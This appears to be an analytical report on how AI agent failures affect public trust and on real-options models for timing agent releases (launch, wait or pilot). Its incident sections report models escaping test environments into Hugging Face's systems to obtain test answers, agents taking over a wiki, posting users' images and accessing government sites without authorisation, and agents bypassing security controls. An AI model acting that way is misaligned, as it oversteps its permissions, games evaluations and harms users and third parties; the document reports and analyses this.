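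These studies show that category-wide blame exists and is stronger for algorithms than for people. They provide much less evidence about how large it is in a market or how long it lasts. Participants gave their judgements soon after reading about a failure, and someone who thinks another agent is more likely to fail may still use it if it saves them three hours a week. The Philippine vaccine scare remains better evidence that category-wide blame can be large and last for years.

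In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a course schedule with a simulated human adviser, who sometimes failed to notice an invalid choice. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule, but those who had seen an error trusted the adviser less. When an AI assistant caught the error, trust in the assistant did not rise. No AI failed in this study, so it cannot show how an AI failure affects trust, but it suggests that an agent may have trouble building up trust by correcting people's mistakes.

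### Willingness to delegate again

Most of these experiments tested forecasting tools, government algorithms or robots, but Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in *Babysitting AI Agents*. From 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, they identified 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a task and sorted the failures into 23 types. In July and August 2026, they asked 73 experienced users to take part in a study in which each user read scenarios illustrating five of these types. Participants rated on five-point scales how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent afterwards.

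The type of failure made a large difference. When an agent bypassed a security control to finish its task, average severity was 4.24, and willingness to delegate again was 2.14, about 0.9 points lower than for other failures. Exposing private information was almost as serious, at 4.14. Asking for permission when the user had already told the agent to proceed had an average severity of 1.93. A company can probably make a new agent ask often without losing much trust, though people may react differently to repeated unnecessary questions than to the single one in the scenario.

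People who had experienced a type of failure were less troubled by it than people who only imagined it. Of the 365 ratings, 187 came from participants who had experienced the failure. Their willingness to delegate again was 0.87 points higher than that of participants who found the failure plausible but had not experienced it, and they rated it as less serious. Mittal and colleagues connect this to earlier research on risky choices, which found that people gave more weight to a risk they had read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Experienced users had also found remedies. One discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the work by hand, began reviewing every change before accepting it, and still expected to delegate again.

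If this difference is real, a failure may cost a company more trust among people who read about it than among those it happened to. But everyone in the study was a current and frequent user of agents. Anyone who had given up after a bad experience was not there to answer. A small invented example shows how much that could matter. Suppose 100 people suffer a failure. Thirty of them quit and would rate their willingness to delegate again at 1, while the other 70 carry on and would rate it at 4. The true average is

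0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 4 = 3.1,

but a survey of current users will reach only the 70 and report 4.0. The missing 30 people create a gap of 0.9 points, about as large as the one in the study. The finding is therefore compatible with experience making people more tolerant, and also with three in ten users leaving for good.

Participants also tended to expect more serious types of failure to be harder to notice (across the 23 types, the correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of private information said it had happened to them, but others may have had data exposed without knowing. Users may trust an agent partly because they have not discovered its failures, and that trust could fall suddenly when a company, a journalist or a researcher reveals them.

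Less serious failures seem to fade from memory. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall an agent failing them, only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery said they had experienced it, yet nobody had mentioned it unprompted. An L above zero probably requires an agent failure more memorable than the daily irritations of using one.

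### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual restrictions reduced. The models left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's production systems to get the test answers. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped them. OpenAI said the most capable model involved was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In a later account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI still called this the most severe case of its kind it had found.

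On 7 September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. On 16 September, the company disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

The case closest to ordinary users came on 25 September, when Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported 53 instances in which agents had taken images that people had put into ChatGPT and posted them to image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had removed most but not all of the images. The images came from users who had not opted out of training on their data. Three days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed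 Australian government websites without authorisation in June, and said it should have responded better.

On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had acted in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic. This was the largest number reported. About ten days earlier, OpenAI had found roughly two dozen, according to a person cited by Reuters.

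The two totals do not show a thousandfold rise in failures, because the larger one covers more than one company and includes unsuccessful attempts, internal tests and exercises in which staff tried to provoke bad behaviour. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. As Mills notes, the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate produces a large count. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of deliberately difficult tests, where it could not complete the task any other way. A million runs at that rate would produce 15,000 incidents. We can infer little from the count about how often an agent would fail at a task such as booking a flight.

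The Hugging Face break-in, the Australian access and the leaked images all arose from OpenAI's own training or testing, not from customers' use of agents, so releasing the agents to fewer customers would not have prevented them. A company that wants to protect trust through staged rollout therefore needs gates for internal use as well, especially when a model under test can reach the internet. OpenAI has since paused training of its most capable models while it adds safeguards.

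For the same reason, the incidents are indirect evidence about L. They show how the public reacts to alarming news about AI agents, but not how customers react when an agent loses their money. In the German wiki and Australian cases, the failure was also poorly disclosed, so either the failure or the disclosure could have caused any loss of trust.

### Opinion and use after the disclosures

Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) gives polling from before and after the late-September disclosures. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, a net score of −9. In a survey from 1 to 5 October, the shares were 46% and 45%, a net score of +1. Opinion of AI improved during a month in which OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents.

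Some of that ten-point improvement in net favourability could be chance. If each poll reached about 1,000 people, sampling error alone could move the figure by around eight points between two polls.

The September poll also came after the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't serve as a baseline for the year's incidents. Navigator gives earlier figures for only two groups. Among Republicans, net favourability was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in October. Among men aged 55 and over, it went from +10 to −10 to +12. In both groups, opinion in October was close to where it had been seven months before the break-in. These figures are the closest available here to a comparison of opinion before July and after September, and they suggest a dip followed by a quick recovery. But the groups are small, so their scores vary more by chance, and Navigator singled them out because they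 liked AI more than other Americans did in October.

The recovery may also have a political explanation. Shortly before the October poll, President Trump held a summit with technology companies and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. A 16-point rise among Republicans is what we would expect if many of them were following his lead. If so, both the fall and the recovery in their opinion of AI may have had little to do with AI agents.

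Navigator found that 56% of Americans used AI at least weekly in October, up seven points since December 2025. Americans also signed up for agents while the news was at its worst. Meta launched Muse the day after Fortune's report on the German wiki, and millions of people were soon using it. There was therefore no general boycott of agents, but we can't tell how many more people would have signed up if there had been less bad news. Muse's customers may also have seen the incidents as OpenAI's problem.

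People who say they distrust AI often use it anyway. In the October poll, 35% of those with an unfavourable view reported using AI. They made up about

0.45 × 0.35 ≈ 16%

of all Americans, or roughly one in six. This is less contradictory than it sounds. A pollster asks about AI as a whole, which may bring to mind job losses, fake videos or Elon Musk, whereas a user is deciding whether a particular tool will help with a particular task. Employers may also expect staff to use it. And someone can dislike what AI is doing to society while seeing no benefit in personally giving it up, just as many people who complain about traffic continue to drive.

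Weekly use is also a poor measure of trust in agents. A person who asks a chatbot for recipes every week counts as a weekly user, even after deciding never to connect an email account. To estimate L, it would be more useful to know how many people respond to an incident by withdrawing permissions, lowering their spending limits or going back to approving each step. Many people could do so while the number of weekly users continued to rise.

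None of these polls can isolate the effect of the incidents. Technology leaders were calling for a slowdown in September, the White House was promoting AI, and companies were launching new products. Use can also rise even when something is holding it back. If weekly use had been on course to reach 60% by October, a result of 56% would mean that something had lowered it by four points, even though the published figure was a gain of seven. To measure the incidents' effect, a pollster would need to question the same people before and after, and compare those who had heard about the incidents with similar people who had not.

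### A provisional estimate of L

One way to estimate L from this evidence is to multiply three numbers: the share of potential users who hear about a failure, the share of those who stop using the product because of it, and the share of those who never return. This assumes that all users are worth about the same to the company.

For a serious security failure by one agent, suppose 80% hear about it, half of them stop using that agent and 70% of those never come back. Then

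L = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.28.

The first share may be too high even for major news. In the Navigator poll, 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about an executive order that officially renamed AI. The second share is based on people's low willingness to delegate again after a security failure, adjusted somewhat because they may be more forgiving in practice than they expect. The third is based on the record of earlier technologies and has no support from the experiments, which were too short to show whether people return.

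The same 80% might hear about the failure, but the continued growth in use suggests that far fewer would give up AI agents as a category. If 10% of those who heard did, and 30% of those never returned, L would be 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.02. Even if everyone heard and the other two shares doubled, L would be only 0.12.

These numbers are rough guesses, and they leave out losses from legal bans or withdrawn investment. The estimate for the product is also weaker than the calculation makes it look, because its second share depends heavily on the security-failure scenarios in the study by Mittal and colleagues. Seventeen people rated those scenarios, and 12 of them had never experienced such a failure.

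## Valuing delay when a failure can close off later deployment

An L of 0.28, the rough estimate for a serious security failure, measures how much a company could lose. Whether the company should wait also depends on what is lost during the delay, when customers go without a useful agent and the company goes without their money. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, in a field now called real options. A financial option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a set price. A real option is the same kind of right over a project, such as building a factory or releasing a product.

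### Decisions that cannot be reversed

Part of the theory came from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, asked when to develop land if nobody can restore it afterwards. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the problem with two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a piece of land or preserves it, without knowing how valuable the preserved land will be later. The planner learns that value at the start of the second period, but can only use it to decide whether to develop if the land was preserved in the first.

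Some invented numbers show what this is worth. Suppose a developed valley will be worth 10 in the second period, while a preserved one will be worth either 0 or 16 with equal probability, or 8 on average. A planner who compares the averages will develop now. A planner who waits can develop if the preserved valley turns out to be worth 0 and keep it if it turns out to be worth 16, so the expected value is

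0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13.

That is 3 more than the 10 from developing. The planner should develop immediately only if that earns more than 3 extra in the first period. Arrow and Fisher called this amount the quasi-option value.

The 3 comes entirely from learning. As Fisher points out, the option to postpone would be worthless if the planner learned nothing in the meantime. A company that holds back its agent for a year without testing it or learning from anyone else gives up a year of benefits for nothing.

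Fisher treats quasi-option value as equivalent to the option value used in investment theory. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning once the planner has chosen to preserve, whereas the investment version is the net value of preserving. In the valley example, if a first period of development would earn 1, the learning is still worth 3, but the net gain from waiting is 2. The distinction matters for AI agents because a company can learn a great deal from a year of testing and still lose more by waiting than the learning is worth.

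### Why only bad news matters

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Widgets sell for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building it now yields an expected profit of $300.

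Waiting is better, even though building now looks like a good investment. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth $386 today. The firm loses a year's income but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that turns out to be worth $550. The advantage of waiting disappears if the factory costs less than $642, or if the chance of a price rise is above 88%.

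If the good price is $500 instead of $150, building now and waiting both become worth $1,750 more, so waiting is still ahead by $86. If instead the bad price falls from $50 to $25, the advantage of waiting grows to $211. A firm that waits can still build when the news is good, so the size of the good news doesn't affect the timing. Economists call this the bad news principle.

The principle comes from *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), which derives a rule for when a firm should commit to an investment. The firm should commit now only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the investment will prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake. Uncertainty that will not shrink soon does not affect the decision, since waiting would not help. Bernanke also notes that the basic model leaves out what the firm may learn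 by investing, much as developers learn about an agent's faults from real use.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

The factory's owner gets only one piece of news. In practice, information keeps arriving, and a firm must decide each day whether to wait for more. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) solved a version of this problem, and a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Pindyck made the approach widely known.

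Suppose a firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to obtain a project worth X. The value X moves up and down unpredictably, and its volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm should invest once

X ≥ b ÷ (b − 1) × I.

Here b is the percentage by which the option's value rises when X rises by 1%. At the moment of investing, the option is worth what the firm gets by using it, X − I, and an extra dollar of X adds a dollar to the option's value. A 1% rise in X therefore raises that value by X ÷ (X − I) per cent. Setting this equal to b and rearranging gives the rule.

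The size of b depends on the volatility, the interest rate r and the payout rate δ, which is the share of the project's value that a firm forgoes each year by not owning it. Pindyck's formula is

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²].

If the interest and payout rates are equal, this simplifies to b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). With both rates at 4% and volatility at 20%, 2r/σ² is 0.08 ÷ 0.04 = 2. Then b = ½ + √2.25 = 2, and the required ratio of value to cost is b ÷ (b − 1) = 2 ÷ 1 = 2.

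| Volatility | Interest rate | Payout rate | b | Required ratio of value to cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 4% | 1.57 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 4% | 4% | 1.37 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 3.56 | 1.4 |

McDonald and Siegel found that for "surprisingly reasonable" assumptions the firm should wait to invest until the project is worth twice its cost, whereas under an ordinary profit calculation it would invest as soon as the project was worth slightly more than its cost. More volatility raises the required value. A higher cost of waiting lowers it, as the last row shows, and if waiting is expensive enough, the ordinary calculation is correct.

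### What a company cannot take back

The standard model does not establish that an agent's benefits must be twice its costs before a company releases it, because the model assumes that the firm loses I for certain when it invests. A developer has already spent much of its money by the time an agent is ready, and it can withdraw the agent within hours. On these grounds alone, a release is easy to reverse, and option theory gives little reason to delay it.

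Withdrawing the agent doesn't restore the trust the company has lost. Unlike the cost of a factory, this loss happens only if the agent fails. Waiting also gives incomplete protection against it, because a company that tests an agent for a year may still miss the fault, whereas Pindyck's firm learns the price for certain after a year.

The bad news principle also needs a change. In the factory example, better future prospects do not affect the timing. With an agent, a failure destroys later value, so the more valuable the future is, the more a company has to lose by launching too soon.

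### Launch, wait or pilot

To illustrate these differences, suppose that later value, V, is 900 and a clean first year of full release adds 100. The agent has a 20% chance of having a serious flaw. If a flawed agent is fully released, it fails, which wipes out the first-year benefit, does 50 of harm and destroys a share L of V.

The company has three choices.

- **Launch.** It releases the agent to everyone now.
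- **Wait.** It tests the agent for a year, which repairs 60% of flaws, and then releases it to everyone.
- **Pilot.** It does the same testing and also gives the agent to 5% of users. The pilot earns 5 if the agent is sound. It catches another 30% of flaws, each at a cost of 2.5 in harm and a tenth of the usual trust loss.

Waiting misses 40% of flaws and the pilot misses 10%. In both cases, a missed flaw causes a full-scale failure in the second year. The example uses the same loss for either failure, 50 plus a fixed share of V.

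If the company launches, there is an 80% chance of a sound agent and a 20% chance of a failure:

Launch = 0.8 × (100 + 900) + 0.2 × (900 − 900L − 50) = 970 − 180L.

If it waits, the chance that a flaw survives is 20% × 40%, or 8%:

Wait = 0.92 × 900 + 0.08 × (900 − 900L − 50) = 896 − 72L.

With a pilot, there is an 80% chance that the agent is sound, a 12% chance that testing repairs a flaw, a 6% chance that the pilot catches one and a 2% chance that both miss it:

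Pilot = 0.8 × 905 + 0.12 × 900 + 0.06 × (900 − 90L − 2.5) + 0.02 × (900 − 900L − 50) ≈ 903 − 23L.

| L | Launch | Wait | Pilot | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 896 | 903 | Launch |
| 0.3 | 916 | 874 | 896 | Launch |
| 0.5 | 880 | 860 | 891 | Pilot |
| 0.7 | 844 | 846 | 886 | Pilot |
| 1 | 790 | 824 | 879 | Pilot |

Launching and piloting are equally good when L is about 0.43, and the pilot is better above that. Waiting becomes better than launching when L exceeds about 0.69, but it is never better than the pilot.

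Applying Bernanke's rule to waiting leads to the same answer. By waiting, the company gives up 0.8 × 100 = 80 in first-year benefits but has a 12% chance of preventing a loss of 50 + 900L. Waiting is therefore better than launching when 0.12 × (50 + 900L) is more than 80, which again means L must be above about 0.69. At L = 1, the testing is worth 114, so the net gain from waiting is 34.

### When a pilot is worth it

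At the provisional L of 0.28, launching is better than starting with a pilot. The pilot serves only 5% of users, so it gives up 95 of first-year benefit whenever the agent is sound, or 76 on average. When L is low, the pilot does not prevent enough damage to make up for that loss.

But the answer also depends on how likely a flaw is. If the probability is 30% instead of 20%, the pilot is better than launching whenever L is above 0.23. If it is 10%, launching is best even at L = 1, though only by 895 to 892. Most companies could not say with confidence whether the chance of a serious flaw in a new agent is 10% or 30%, so they cannot decide whether to run a pilot by estimating L alone.

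To be worth much more than waiting, a pilot also has to limit how much trust a failure destroys. At L = 1, if a pilot failure destroys a tenth as much trust as a full-scale one, the pilot is worth 879, which is 55 more than waiting. If it destroys just as much, the pilot is worth 831, only 7 more than waiting, and most of that 7 is income from the pilot's users. A pilot failure could do that much damage because news of it can reach far more people than the pilot did.

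The example also favors the pilot by assuming that testing repairs its 60% of flaws before any pilot user meets them. If the pilot and the tests start on the same day, users may meet a flaw in February that testers would not have found until October. If users meet half of the flaws that testing would have repaired, and every pilot failure destroys as much trust as a full-scale one, the pilot is worth 777 at L = 1, less than either waiting (824) or launching (790). A company can avoid most of this by finishing its ordinary tests before it admits the first user, although the pilot will then start later.

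The pilot must also be able to find the flaws that testing misses. If it catches 5% of flaws instead of 30%, its value at L = 1 falls to 837. This could easily happen with rare faults, because a small pilot may never trigger them.

These figures are averages, and some companies can't safely decide on averages alone. The chance of a full-scale failure is 20% after a launch, 8% after a year of testing and 2% after a pilot. A start-up that would go bankrupt after one such failure might sensibly choose the pilot at an L of 0.3, even though launching is worth 20 more on average. A large company with many other products has less reason to choose the pilot.

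### Why faster progress can favour a later commitment

In Tewari's model of firms adopting AI, rapid progress can be a reason to delay deployment. A firm that installs a system now captures only part of any later improvement, because upgrading may require new software connections, staff training and controls. A firm that waits can install the better system directly. Faster progress therefore raises the value of deploying now, but it can raise the value of waiting or piloting by more.

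In Tewari's illustrative example, today's AI capability is 1 and an installed system captures 20% of later improvement. If expected capability next period rises from 1.8 to 2.4, the value of deploying now increases by 0.114, the value of waiting by 0.146 and the value of a pilot by 0.609. The pilot gains most because the firm has learned how to use AI by the time the better system arrives. If an installed system captures 80% or more of later improvement, deploying now is best whether expected capability is 1.8 or 2.4.

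In this model, a pilot is worth more than waiting only if the firm learns something from it that remains useful when the technology changes. A firm may learn very little from an impressive demonstration built around one AI model's current interface. Tewari also recommends what amounts to a stage gate, because a pilot without one can go on indefinitely. The numbers are not estimates from real firms. Tewari discloses that the subject could affect an AI-focused fund's investments.

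The argument applies less directly to a company releasing an agent, because the company can often give every user a better model overnight. Progress affects its decision mainly through V. In the launch example, doubling V to 1,800 lowers the break-even L between launching and piloting from 0.43 to 0.21, because the company has twice as much to lose for the same first-year benefit. If the first-year benefit also doubles, the break-even L is about 0.46, close to the original 0.43. Faster progress therefore strengthens the case for a pilot mainly when it raises future value by a larger proportion than the first-year benefit.

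### Reputation and the timing of releases

*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that repeatedly updates its AI product while the public learns about its quality. The company knows more than its customers, who see only the imperfect performance and safety results it publishes. It can make a "patch", which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a "pivot", such as a new base model, which is expensive and harder to reverse. Customers adopt the product once their belief in its quality passes a certain level, and a higher price raises that level.

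The best strategy in the model is to patch the product when its quality falls to a lower limit and to pivot when it reaches an upper one. Shortly before either kind of update, the company stops publishing results for a brief period announced in advance. This resembles the familiar pattern of AI releases, with long quiet periods and series of small updates between occasional big launches.

Buhai recommends certifying that companies can undo major releases, using practical tests such as timing a rollback, because in the model debt can distort the timing of a release that is hard to reverse but has little effect on an easily reversed patch. Certification also suits AI agents, since a company that can withdraw an agent's permission within minutes can limit the harm from a failure, though not always the damage to its reputation.

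The model is less helpful for deciding whether to risk a permanent loss of trust. It has no equivalent of L, because good results can raise the public's opinion again after bad results lower it. Buhai has not estimated the model with data, but the paper proposes ways to test it, such as checking whether companies publish fewer results just before a major release.

### Where the comparison with options breaks down

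The formula for b requires a known volatility and the launch example requires a known probability of a flaw, but a company with a new kind of agent knows neither. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2002) study a firm that considers a range of probabilities plausible, can't say which is most likely, and plans for the worst of them.

More ordinary risk makes an investment opportunity more valuable, because the firm can wait and invest only if prospects turn out well. Nishimura and Ozaki show that a wider range of plausible probabilities makes the opportunity less valuable, because the worst case gets worse. Both changes make the firm more likely to wait. The wider range reduces the value of investing now by more than it reduces the value of waiting, since a firm that never invests can't lose the investment.

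Suppose the company in the launch example believes only that the chance of a flaw is between 10% and 40%. If it plans for 40%, it should choose the pilot over launching whenever L is above about 0.13, but if it plans for 10%, it should always launch. Planning for the worst case gives a clear answer, but one that depends entirely on the highest chance of a flaw that someone considered plausible. The company would probably gain more from evidence that narrows the range than from a better formula.

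Option theory also usually assumes that the opportunity will remain after the wait. Pindyck counts the arrival of competitors as a cost of delay, and Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows how the fear of coming second can reduce the value of waiting in a race to build far more powerful AI. The winner of that race takes nearly everything, whereas users of today's agents can switch to a better one later. Even so, a modest loss of customers can change the decision. At L = 1, if a year-long pilot let rivals take a tenth of V, the pilot would be worth 792 and launching 790.

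## What is learned by waiting and what only deployment teaches

The launch, wait and pilot example assumed that a year of testing repairs 60% of an agent's flaws and that a pilot catches another 30%. Waiting would look much better if testing found nearly every flaw, but it would only postpone the first failure if testing found almost none. The right pace therefore depends on how much information about risk comes from time and testing without wider use (learning by waiting) and how much comes only from real use (learning by deploying).

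Since 2023, economists have built several models of how fast society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful, mostly with AI in mind. Their conclusions conflict, largely because their assumptions about learning differ. Most compare companies' choices with those of a "planner", an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's gains and losses.

### When time alone reveals the danger

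*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, in which it turns out to have many harmful uses. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back, and the more capable the technology is, the more damage they will suffer. The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors have switched.

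Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming, given that none has happened yet, and let k be the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Each quiet year is mildly good news, so p falls over time:

dp/dt = −k × p × (1 − p).

This is the same reasoning as for a clean trial, with years in place of tasks. In the paper's numerical example, p starts at 20%, and k is 0.05, which means a disaster that is coming would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, p has fallen to about 8%. The starting value of 20% is a rough choice. Acemoglu and Lensman doubled the roughly 10% chance of existential catastrophe that AI experts had given in a survey, to cover lesser harms.

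The planner switches a sector to the new technology once

this year's gain from switching > p × k × h × the loss from being stuck,

where h is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. With h at 50%, a sector that switches at the start has a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5% chance per year of getting stuck in a disaster. As p falls and the new technology pulls ahead of the old one, more sectors pass the test, starting with those where the damage would be smallest.

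Adoption in the example is very slow, though it speeds up over time. The old technology grows by 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 4%, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years. Under the rule, no sector switches for about 18 years, half have switched by about year 35, and the rest follow within a decade.

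If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster growth delays full adoption because the damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% has a present value of 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8%, its present value is 500. With faster growth, the least dangerous sectors still switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the more dangerous ones switch later.

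Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth speeds up adoption when the damage is smaller than the sector's output with the new technology. An agent that sorts email probably meets this condition, but one that runs a hospital's drug orders may not. The result is therefore a reason to hold back particular uses of fast-improving agents, but only a weak reason to hold back all of them. One policy in the paper keeps the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the other sectors choose freely.

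The weak point of Acemoglu and Lensman's model is its assumption that people learn about a technology's dangers equally fast whether everybody uses it or nobody does. That is hard to believe of an agent whose faults depend on what its users ask for and how closely they watch it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they acknowledge that early adoption might also teach people how to use it safely.

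Learning by waiting takes work, and that work may go badly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models an AI laboratory that must keep the monthly risk of losing control of its AI below a limit without falling too far behind schedule. In the paper's main scenario, safety research has to reduce the risk by a factor of about 57. If the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research, each halving of the risk takes 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17 of the 30 months that the schedule allows for all development. If the research were half as productive, it would need at least 34 months, and the laboratory would have to exceed its risk limit or miss its deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The paper is about catastrophes rather than errors such as failed hotel bookings, but a company that proposes another year of testing faces the same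 uncertainty about what the time will achieve, and it should be able to say which faults it expects to remove.

### When harm shows only in use

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using the technology. In each of the model's two periods, full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the technology is harmful, damage d. The chance that the planner discovers an existing harm equals x, the share of possible adoption that takes place in the first period.

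Suppose b = 1, d = 4 and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so a benefit in the second period counts for 90% of the same benefit in the first. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology only if the chance of harm, p, was below 25%.

If adoption is reversible, the planner can adopt fully, find out for certain whether the technology is harmful and stop if it is. That is worth

b − pd + δ(1 − p)b.

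At a 20% chance of harm, this comes to 1 − 0.8 + 0.72 = 0.92. At 35%, the first period loses 0.4 on average, but the second adds 0.9 × 0.65 ≈ 0.59, so full adoption is still worth about 0.19. The planner accepts the expected first-period loss to find out whether harm occurs. Adoption stops being worthwhile only when p exceeds (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb) = 1.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 39%.

If adoption is irreversible, anyone who adopts in the first period is stuck with the damage in the second. As long as the planner would go on to full adoption after a clean first period, the value is

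(x + δ)(b − pd) + δp(d − b) × x(1 − x).

The part after the plus sign is the value of learning. The technology is harmful with probability p, the planner discovers this with probability x, and the discovery protects the share 1 − x that has not yet adopted. If nobody adopts, the planner discovers nothing. If everybody adopts, there is no one left to protect. The best level of adoption lies between the two:

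x = [b − pd + δp(d − b)] ÷ [2δp(d − b)].

At a 20% chance of harm, this is (0.2 + 0.54) ÷ 1.08, or about 69%.

| Chance of harm | Best first-period adoption if reversible | If irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 28% | 100% | 42% |
| 35% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% |

At 28%, first-period adoption loses value on average and nobody can undo it, yet the planner still exposes 42% of users for the sake of the information. Irreversible adoption stops paying at about 29%. (The January 2024 draft misprints the formulas for the 39% threshold and for x, and puts this last cut-off at 33%, but its own equations give the figures above.)

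*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the article it published, concludes that learning in the real world turns the precautionary argument "on its head". That fairly describes the reversible case. In the irreversible case, the possibility of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder.

Gans also considers "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. If adoption is reversible, lab learning gives the planner no reason to speed up or slow down, because the results will arrive anyway. Lab tests work well for products that behave the same way after release, such as building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For example, a test might show that AI makes students' work harder to assess but miss the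 new ways of learning that develop over several years.

The model's main weakness is that the chance of discovery rises only in proportion to adoption. A pilot with 5% of users has a 5% chance of exposing a harm that exists. If the probability of harm was 35% beforehand, a pilot that exposes none lowers it only to 34%, which is still too high to go ahead. For such a result to change the decision, the pilot would have to include at least 38% of users. When adoption is reversible, the best choice under the model is therefore always to release to everyone or to no one. Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, nevertheless calls for more small-scale experiments, which may be good advice but doesn't follow from this part of the model.

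When testing an agent for rare faults, the number of tasks it performs matters more than the share of the eventual market the trial covers. A trial of 10,000 tasks is equally likely to reveal a rare fault whether the company hopes to have a hundred thousand customers or a hundred million.

### How large a test a developer would choose

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow for this by assuming that the first testers teach the most. If m people take part in a test and K people would be enough to guarantee useful information, the chance of getting it is

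(m ÷ K)^a,

where a is between 0 and 1. Suppose that a is 0.5 and K is the whole population. A test with 1% of people then has a 10% chance of producing useful information, a test with 5% has a 22% chance, and a test with 25% has a 50% chance. Under this assumption a small test is always worth running if the technology is too risky to release outright, because the information from the first few testers is worth more than the harm they may cause.

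The best test size depends on R, the value of the information per member of the population divided by the expected net harm of exposing one more person now. With these values of a and K, the best test includes a share (R ÷ 2)² of the population. If the information is worth 20 per person and each tester causes 50 more in expected harm than in benefit, R is 0.4 and the test should include 4% of people. A developer that bears only part of the harm might put the net harm at 20 instead of 50, which would raise R to 1 and the test size to 25%. If the developer's share of the harm is smaller than the price it can charge, it faces no net harm from exposing more people, so it skips the test and releases the product to everyone.

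Developers in the model therefore skip testing too often, and when they do test, they expose too many people. Optimism about the risks makes both mistakes worse.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that making developers pay for the harm they cause is an effective remedy if developers and regulators agree about the risks. If they disagree, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases the product anyway. A tax charged in advance could correct for each developer's optimism, but developers would then pretend to be worried to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose that the regulator limit the size of the test, then approve or withdraw the product based on the results. The regulator can do this without knowing what the developer believes.

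Limits on liability are a further reason not to rely on damages alone. *Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (2020) describes the ideal as testing until the risk is clear, then launching or abandoning the product. A firm whose liability is capped has too little reason to test for that long. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, a regulator can get firms to test more by setting smaller penalties for those that gathered stronger evidence of safety before launch. An agent's developer could produce such evidence fairly easily by recording every test.

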